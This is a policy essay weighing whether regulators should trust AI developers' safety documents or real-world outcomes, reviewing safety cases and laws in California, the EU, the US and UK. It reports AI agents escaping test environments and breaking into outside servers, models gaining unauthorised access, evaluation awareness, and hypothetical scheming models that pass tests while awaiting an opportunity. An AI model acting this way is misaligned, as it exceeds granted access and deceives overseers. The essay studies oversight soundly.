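# Should regulators trust AI developers' documented safety processes or their outcomes?

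## What a regulator is asked to trust

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose systems, write assessments of how dangerous their own systems are. A regulator has to decide how far to rely on these assessments. The developer knows more about the system than anyone else, but also has an interest in releasing it.

One document of this kind is the *Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, issued in August. In the section on misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing ends their developer did not intend, Anthropic makes eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from the misalignment it already knows about is low. It then lists limitations, including that the models may be better at covert action than it believes. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks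 rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, had raised its overall rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

Suppose a regulator with the power to restrict the models receives the report and must decide how much weight to give it. The report is a long argument from an interested party, and the catastrophe the regulator most fears has not happened. That would be true if the argument were right, but in most years it would also be true if the argument were somewhat wrong.

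### Planning, acting, results

A firm plans, acts and produces results, and a regulator can set rules for any of these stages. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies regulation by the stage it targets. Technology-based regulation targets the acting stage by specifying the equipment a firm must install or the steps it must follow. Performance-based regulation specifies a result the firm must reach or avoid and leaves the means to the firm. Management-based regulation requires the firm to plan for, document and manage its own risks, but lets it choose how.

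In AI, a technology-based rule might require a particular kind of encryption for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A performance-based rule might penalise a developer whose model helps someone break into a hospital's network. A management-based rule would require a developer to work out for itself which severe risks its models pose, choose tests and safeguards, write all this down and follow it.

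American meat and poultry firms have had to do something similar since the Department of Agriculture issued new rules in 1996. Each firm lists the hazards at every stage after food enters the plant. It finds the points in production where it can remove or reduce them, sets a limit for each point, monitors whether the limits are met, plans what to do when one is exceeded, and keeps records. Inspectors can read the plan and records and take their own samples, but they do not approve the plan in advance. A firm breaks the rules if its plan falls short of the requirements or if it ships contaminated food, so even this scheme, one of Coglianese and Lazer's main examples of regulation through planning, also checks results.

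An AI developer's safety process is the set of procedures, analyses and decisions it uses to judge whether a system is safe enough, together with the documents that record them. In its safety framework, the developer publishes which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. In periodic risk reports, it makes its case for how large the severe risks from its current models are. How to classify a rule that only requires publication depends on its purpose. Coglianese and Lazer would count it as an elementary form of management-based regulation if the purpose is to make managers attend to their own risks. If the purpose is to inform the public, they treat disclosure as the goal of the rule and not as a separate kind of regulation.

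### The anatomy of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and aerospace and car makers now use it too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the burden of proof lies on the developer, because the system is presumed unsafe until convincing arguments show otherwise.

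Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps as research and not as the basis for a release decision. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, then went through it as outsiders. DeepMind's claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The argument has two premises. To cause severe harm in this way a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, a working grasp of its own circumstances. And Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two. With H for severe harm through scheming, S for stealth and A for awareness:

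H requires (S and A); the model does not have (S and A); therefore no H.

The logic is valid, so any doubt has to be about the premises. DeepMind offers the model's poor results on a set of test tasks as evidence that it lacks the abilities, and cites published papers and its own threat modelling as evidence that harm would require them. The evidence for the second premise assumes that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. Barrett and colleagues reply with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines even though nobody was hiding anything. The outage contradicts the assumption as worded, but because it was an accident, it is weak evidence about how a deliberate saboteur would fare.

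A safety case also has to define "safe enough" and specify where the claim applies. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose a threshold (for a single incident, losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties). They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Buhl and colleagues' paper gives an invented example of a more precise case, in which the developer undertakes to show that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. The case lapses once improvements to the system exceed a stated margin.

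That example also shows why process and outcomes are less separate than the usual contrast suggests. A safety case is part of the process, but its main claim has to be about an outcome. For Buhl and colleagues, "we tested the system with the best available techniques" does not qualify. Safety engineers would add that the process should begin much earlier than it does in AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases mostly justify release once the model already exists. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely justifies a decision already made.

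*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts most of the arguments that AI developers can offer into a few types. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. A red team (people who play the attacker) lists the ways a catastrophe might happen and designs proxy tasks that any model capable of causing one could also do. The developer then shows that the model fails these tasks even after being trained to do them. The argument's weakness is that the red team will not think of every strategy. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be dangerous without restrictions but claims that monitoring and other safeguards would stop it.

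If neither of those works, the developer needs a trustworthiness argument, which holds that the model could do the damage but reliably will not. This is much harder to support with tests, because a model that was only waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave would pass them. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in roughly that order as systems grow more capable, and eventually to rely on the testimony of AI advisers about other AI systems. Anthropic already combines these arguments. It makes an inability argument about covert capabilities, a trustworthiness argument that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely, and a control argument that harm would probably be mitigated. The report also has a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment.

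### What counts as an outcome

A regulator could look at what the system does in the world instead of the developer's reasoning. But people use "outcome" to mean harm, incidents or test results, which are not equally good evidence.

Harm is the plainest outcome. Risk reports concern harm on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, so in practice a regulator observes its absence. Reviewers give that absence some weight. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, though it found several supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

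An incident is a real-world failure short of catastrophe. In a near miss, luck or a safeguard prevents the damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Because the systems they entered were real, these events belong with outcomes rather than test scores.

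A regulator who ignored the developer's documents and counted only incidents would still have relied on the developer to find them. Anthropic found three of the four incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a batch, which the company came across in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned the batch and found the fourth incident, which dated from January. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and nothing else as severe.

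Test results are substitutes for outcomes, as Anthropic has openly acknowledged. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as saying that a "safer" model is one that "scored better on a set of evals someone built". A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but would fail the person who needed help. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness and can make its behaviour in the test a poor guide to its behaviour in use. The usual classification of rules somewhat obscures the problem. Coglianese and Lazer count a requirement that a product pass a safety test as performance-based because the test stands in for the result, but if the test is poor, a regulator enforcing that rule is trusting whoever designed it.

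### Four degrees of deference

Deference means giving weight to another body's judgment because of who made it or how it was made, without making the judgment again. The table lists the degrees of deference a regulator can show, from least to most.

| What the regulator does | What it still takes from the developer |
|---|---|
| Redo the assessment: run its own tests and form its own estimate of the risk | Access to the system and accurate information about it |
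| Test the reasoning: ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and look for gaps | The evidence, as the developer reports it |
| Check the procedure: confirm that the developer did what its framework requires | The evidence, and the soundness of the framework |
| Accept the conclusion | Everything |

Deferring less to the developer takes more work. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case tested only the reasoning, and a single round of comments took six people about a day a week for three months. Checking that a developer followed its own framework presumably takes much less work, but it would miss a framework that sets the danger thresholds in the wrong place. This is why Buhl and colleagues require a safety case to justify the framework itself, as well as show that the developer followed it.

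Testing the reasoning can also reveal things that checking only the conclusion would miss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) deals with the danger that AI systems speed up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A regulator who asked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed the second finding, which may be more useful for deciding what to do next.

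No official can redo everything, so officials must choose which parts of a case to take on trust. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a later paper by some of the people who reviewed DeepMind's case (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues), describes a method for this. For each part of the case, decision-makers record whether they have "direct grasp", meaning they could reconstruct and defend that part themselves, or are relying on "warranted deference". If they defer, they must understand what the part does in the argument and state their grounds for trusting the people who produced it. They also list what they do not understand and ask whether the decision depends on each item. If it does, they must close the gap, give a reason for deferring, or treat the gap as a reason not to decide.

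The method's tests of a decision-maker's understanding have not yet been run, but the worry behind it still seems sound. A good safety case used to be decent evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. With AI tools writing more of the material, a document can be coherent without anyone having that understanding. An over-polished case can also be coherent because somebody left out awkward facts or expert disagreement.

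### Private review and contested review

Whether a regulator should defer to a developer's safety review depends partly on who has had a chance to object. In a purely private review, the developer's own staff check its argument using evidence nobody else sees, and the developer decides what to publish. A contested review lets people with different interests see the evidence, object, and get a reasoned answer from someone other than the argument's author.

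The outside reviews of Anthropic's August report fall between these. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), working for METR, used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. For the November review of the section on automated research, METR had a private version of the report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. That review was part of a wider study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. Scripps News reports, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that redactions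 in that study limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though the companies it partners with give it access to their models and tokens, the credit for running them.

Outsiders conducted both reviews, and both were made public. But in the Anthropic review, only outsiders Anthropic had let in saw the evidence, and no third party could rule on disagreements between METR and Anthropic. By contrast, DeepMind's safety case was public, so anyone could object to it, but the company's role in the review was little more than clarifying its main claim beforehand and having a chance to comment on a draft.

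In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants outside investigators, including her colleagues at METR, to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own view and tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one. She accepts that trade secrets and limited staff will prevent full disclosure. Publishing this way would let more people object, but it would not by itself oblige anyone to answer them.

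People hold roughly three views on what a regulator should trust. Some think the regulator should defer to a developer's documented safety process if the process meets set requirements and the developer can show that it followed them. Others think the regulator should judge developers by what their systems do and give the documents little independent weight. A third group thinks the regulator should defer to a developer's reasoning only after outsiders with different interests have seen the evidence, challenged it and received a reasoned answer.

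## How current AI rules divide trust between process and outcomes

Any government that regulates frontier AI must decide who writes the safety standard, who checks it, and what happens when a developer follows a bad one. California lets developers write their own standards and penalises developers that break theirs. The European Union adds a legal duty to reduce severe risks, and its officials can examine a model and restrict it. At the US federal level, the leading developers have signed a voluntary accord, and the government has separately held back particular models before release. The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute.

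| Regime | Who writes the standard | Who checks | If a developer follows a poor process | Outcomes that trigger action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The Attorney General, who can sue | No penalty for the poor process itself | A short list of serious incidents, which the developer must report |
| EU AI Act | Legislators set the duties, a code of practice adds detail, and the developer writes its own framework | The AI Office | Officials can demand better safeguards or restrict the model | Serious incidents, which the developer must report, and official concern about a severe risk |
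| White House accord | The developer | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal consequence | None specified |
| US pre-release review | Nobody has published one | Federal officials | Officials may hold the model back anyway | Feared misuse, with no published threshold |
| United Kingdom | The developer | The AI Security Institute, if the developer cooperates | No consequence under any frontier AI law | None under any frontier AI law |

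### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and a California State Assembly analysis said SB 53 takes "a very light-touch approach". The act covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its main duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year.

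These large developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards for models that cross them, and the risks of using models inside the company. But the act does not require developers to set the thresholds in the right place, and it does not specify how good a safeguard must be. Another of the ten subjects is the use of third parties to assess risk. Read literally, the act would let a developer cover this subject by explaining that it seldom uses third parties.

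SB 53 does not require a developer's framework to be adequate. The legislature wrote that safety will depend partly on "frontier developers taking due care", but only in the act's opening findings, which carry no penalty. A developer can also rewrite its framework. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the justification.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders have little chance to object to the developer's reasoning about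 models it has not released.

The ban on false statements comes closest to a check on quality. A developer that knew its safeguards were weak and called them strong would be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that honestly and reasonably believed in a poor framework would not violate it by calling the framework good.

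The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalties give developers some reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a specific promise is easier to break.

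Outcomes enter SB 53 mainly through incident reports. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed routes;
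- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This list could miss the best-known AI incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Unless it caused deaths, injuries or enormous damage, the attack would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth definition describes. Newsom seems to have noticed the gap, because in September he ordered officials to work with experts on recommendations, including one to extend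 incident reports to loss-of-control events.

SB 53 also bars developers from punishing employees who are responsible for assessing or managing these risks for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the developer has fully followed its framework. These reports can alert the state to a poor process before an incident occurs, but the act gives the state no power to order a better one.

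*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is named after SB 53's approach, which lets developers design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. In the report's account, the law has the modest purpose of generating evidence for later policy. It has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows larger penalties for repeat violations.

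California's Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that follows the designated rule then satisfies California's. The state therefore has to judge the federal rule's quality before relying on it, which it does not do for developers' frameworks.

### The accusations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Neither is a legal case, because only the Attorney General can bring one under the act. Both accusations depend on whether OpenAI followed its own documents.

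The dispute in February was over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated as a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such models, in case they acted deceptively or hid their abilities, and that the Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded to Fortune that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI therefore both wrote the rule and interpreted it when releasing the model in dispute. The Midas Project countered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

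The September accusation needs less interpretation. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The company committed in it to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

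OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under a separate internal document, the Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra that document's highest rating for cyber risk, so the missing tier may matter little for cyber offence. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger behind the Hugging Face attack. The nonprofit's founder, Tyler Johnston, described how little SB 53 demands: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." The group complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that developers write largely inadequate standards and are then graded against them.

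OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face itself, under laws much older than SB 53. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days while OpenAI missed the signs of their escape, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It describes the attack as foreseeable because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness.

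The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 does not, since SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants injunctions and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation, which is far below SB 53's ceiling. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta told the press conference the court order should make OpenAI develop and test its models safely.

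This case began with an outcome, but OpenAI's safety documents are part of the evidence. The state alleges that the company told the public it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, then failed to follow its own internal policies. A regulator that ignored the documents could still have argued that the testing was dangerous, but would have found it harder to show that OpenAI misled anyone.

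Even after a visible attack, the state depends on the company for most of the facts. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which doesn't mean there were 80 confirmed attacks. The state says in its complaint that the company otherwise answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state says the full scope of the problem is unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered "detailed questions". OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that OpenAI has since published detailed technical and independent reports. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was reported.

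### California's auditors

Two months before the lawsuit, Newsom had signed two laws about who may audit AI companies. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029. An auditor may not review its own earlier work, have a financial interest likely to impair its objectivity, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors with state credentials. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

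Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the incentive is legal protection. If someone sues over harm from a model, the developer's audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. SB 813 therefore explicitly defers to process to a small degree, and courts will have to decide how much weight an audit carries.

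How much an audit shows may depend on what the auditor examined. The two laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. For a frontier developer, that mostly means SB 53, which mostly requires the developer to follow its own framework. An auditor could check this thoroughly without judging the framework itself. Auditors in the higher tier must show that they can assess AI risks, so they should at least be able to judge it. Newsom's September order goes further and has officials consider independent verification of the frameworks themselves, auditors working inside AI companies, and a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

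### The European Union's backstop

The EU AI Act imposes a stronger duty than California's law. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A provider can therefore be in breach if it leaves a severe risk unmitigated, even if it follows its own plan.

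The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A provider that signs the code's safety chapter still writes its own framework and decides which level of risk is acceptable, but it has to justify that choice to the AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but it makes compliance simpler to show. A signatory can rely on the code until formal European standards exist, while other providers have to show the Commission that they meet the Act's duties by some other adequate means. The Commission defers to a process it helped to shape, which is safer than deferring to whatever process the developer has.

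It has also kept the power to look behind the documents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce three articles that go progressively further:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a provider.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code.
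- Article 93 lets it request measures from the provider. It can ask for better safeguards if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, and it can ask the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.

A provider that refuses a request from the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can act before any harm occurs. Good paperwork can lower the chance that officials look closely at a model, but it can't prevent them from doing so. How well this works will depend on whether the AI Office has the staff to recognise a poor safety argument.

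### Washington's accord and its unpublished standard

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. The National Law Review describes the accord's four layers of control. A developer monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems. An outside auditor or evaluator tests the controls again, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the reports from both.

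This is a process for checking a process, borrowed from finance and other industries where management is not the only judge of its own controls. But the accord is voluntary. Although Trump called it "morally binding", it provides for no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. It doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor or what the auditor must test, and it doesn't require companies to publish the results. If an auditor finds a serious problem, the board committee should make sure it is fixed, but the accord doesn't require the company to stop using the model in the meantime. Its signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

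Federal officials have also intervened directly in releases. Earlier in the year the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its model Mythos, apparently because it feared the model's hacking abilities would reach people who would misuse them. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific legal authority to block a release and no set threshold for doing so. In June, Trump signed an executive order for what it described as a voluntary testing programme, with government access to leading models before release. The administration then used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its newest model, Fable, for a few weeks. At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies.

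An October article in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, had reached the same view in June. Writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he objected that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get permission. Without a standard, he expects officials to refuse every request. He still thinks the government is right to worry about catastrophic risk.

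Federal officials have stopped releases without publishing any rules, unlike California, which publishes its rules under SB 53 but has no say over releases. Officials who can block a release don't have to trust the developer's documents or wait for an outcome, which is an advantage when a model is dangerous. But without published rules, developers cannot prepare a good safety case for the review, and outsiders cannot tell whether the officials judged well.

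OpenAI has proposed something between the two. Its blueprint for a federal law, which thezvi discusses in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian federal agency, evaluate the most capable models. The agency could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. The law would also override state laws on the same risks. The blueprint is unclear about what should happen if the tests suggest a model is too dangerous. If Congress adopted it as written, the government would know more about each model than California does now, but the developer would still decide whether to release it.

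Reuters reported in mid-November that Congress was still debating AI regulation, including a proposal to make developers of the most powerful models submit them for independent security audits.

### Britain's missing powers

The United Kingdom has one of the strongest official bodies for testing AI, the AI Security Institute, but no law that requires developers to give it access. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned that regulators cannot test AI systems before release, as LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns* reported. A Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade has since gone further in its report *Guardrails for Growth*.

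The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its own systems meet it, so two developers could make the same promise and mean different things. Former employees described commercial pressure, as well as contracts and financial penalties that discourage staff from raising concerns. Independent evaluators had no guaranteed access to models.

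The committee found ten gaps, including no independent verification of developers' safety claims, no mandatory and independently scrutinised assessments before high-risk systems come into use, and no power to halt unsafe development. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the Institute. The regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. The regulator would act during development as well as after release, and a material change in a system's abilities or safeguards would trigger a new assessment. The committee also wants mandatory reporting of near misses, which SB 53 largely leaves out.

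Under this plan the developer would still write the safety argument but would no longer decide what level of safety is enough. The committee would give that decision to ministers, because they answer to Parliament, and the Institute would supply the technical evidence. The committee adds that companies and the public are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and "with what right of challenge".

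The government has so far proposed less. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four safeguards that he hopes other countries will agree to at the G20 summit in Manchester in 2027. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, developers would have to be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts could assess companies' risk management, and humans would have to keep the ability to intervene in AI systems. The proposals as reported do not specify whether a regulator could stop a release if the experts' assessment is bad.

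## The case for trusting a documented process

Most of these regimes leave developers to write their own safety plans. Lobbying may explain some of that, but there is also a serious argument for it, which scholars of regulation developed for meat plants and chemical factories long before anyone applied it to AI. The argument, which does not assume that companies are trustworthy, is that in some industries a regulator will do better by making firms plan, and checking that they do, than by prescribing methods or waiting to judge results.

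### Two questions about an industry

Coglianese and Lazer start from how hard it is for regulators to get information. The type of rule would not matter to a perfectly informed official, who could write the ideal technical specification, set the ideal penalty for each harm, or grade every firm's plan. Real officials have limited money and expertise, so they should choose the type of rule that relies least on the resources they lack.

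The choice depends mostly on how much it costs the government to measure the results it cares about, and on how much firms vary, both from one another and over time. A good proxy is enough for measurement. For example, officials can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from what goes into it, without a detector in the chimney. If firms all do much the same thing for years, a regulator can work out the best method once and require it of everyone.

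| | Firms are alike and stable | Firms vary or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to measure | Prescribe a method or set a result | Set a result |
| Results are costly to measure | Prescribe a method | Require firms to plan |

When a regulator can neither measure the result nor name a method that suits every firm, the firm still knows its own staff and equipment, and may foresee hazards that an inspector would miss. But because other people would bear part of the harm, the firm has too little reason to look for those hazards unless it is required to plan for them.

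Food and chemical safety are both hard to regulate by outcomes. Inspectors can't see or smell most bacteria on a carcass, and the meat sometimes has to ship before the laboratory results come back. Chemical disasters are rare enough that a dangerous plant can have a clean record for years. After the 1984 accident at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,000 people, American regulators looked for new ways to prevent such disasters, and in 1992 they adopted a planning rule. It came to cover more than 25,000 facilities, from refineries to public wastewater plants, which were too varied for a single specification.

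Coglianese and Lazer think planning rules suit problems where the other kinds of rule don't work, but they leave open whether a particular government can make firms plan honestly.

### Why AI seems to fit

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies this argument to AI. A guardrail works because engineers know where the road goes. Regulation likewise depends on generalising about a fairly stable class of products that fail for reasons people understand. AI systems screen for cancer, recommend films and drive cars, and people use general-purpose models for whatever tasks they think of. The systems also differ in their design and training data, and developers change them often. A regulator who tried to write fixed rules for them would know less than the companies, and the rules would soon be out of date.

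A fixed rule can also fail to achieve its purpose. If a rule bans using race as a variable to prevent discrimination, a model can still learn to discriminate by race from postcodes. The ban might even stop developers from discovering the discrimination.

Coglianese and Crum therefore want a "leash", meaning management-based regulation with people inside the firm paying constant attention. The firm would keep looking for ways its system could fail and fixing what it found, and outsiders could read the records. Their example is a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept changing how it classified her. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. The example is slightly awkward for them, since a regulator could surely have thought of night driving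 too. Their better point is that no regulator could anticipate such problems for every use of AI.

Supporters of documented processes still accept fixed rules for well-defined problems. Regulators can give AI-assisted brakes the same test as any other brakes, and a law could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves.

The argument fits frontier AI less well than AI in general. A handful of companies build the most capable models in broadly similar ways, so they vary much less than food processors do. The case has to rest instead on how quickly the models change and how many things each one can do, which is probably enough. Safeguards written for the chatbots of 2023, for example, would barely have covered agents that break out of a test environment.

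Coglianese and Crum qualify this by saying that the strength of a leash should reflect past performance, so outcomes still matter. If a developer's training methods are known to produce models that leak sensitive information, for instance, the regulator might monitor the developer more often, require it to disclose more test results, or insist on approving its plan. By this reasoning, OpenAI should face closer supervision after the Hugging Face attack, however good its documents are.

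Judging developers by their outcomes is difficult because a developer's record depends partly on how hard it looks for incidents, as Anthropic's search of its own transcripts showed. If every incident a company reports leads to tighter restrictions, the company has a reason to search less. A regulator would have to penalise companies more for failing to search than for what they find.

### Trust but verify

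California's argument focuses on what governments need to learn. After vetoing the 2024 bill, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out principles they summed up as "trust but verify". SB 53 later followed those principles.

Bommasani and colleagues begin with what an international scientific report called the "evidence dilemma". The dilemma is that a government that acts early may write useless rules, but if it waits for strong evidence, the harm may happen first. Bommasani and colleagues reply that evidence can include more than harm that has already happened. Nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would be destructive. Simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries also count as evidence.

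AI companies hold much of the evidence about frontier AI, so policy should first aim to uncover it by requiring developers to publish information, protecting whistleblowers, giving outside testers legal protection and collecting reports of harm. Legislators can then write later rules with better knowledge of what they are regulating. On this view, disclosing even a mediocre process is useful because it lets the state see the weaknesses.

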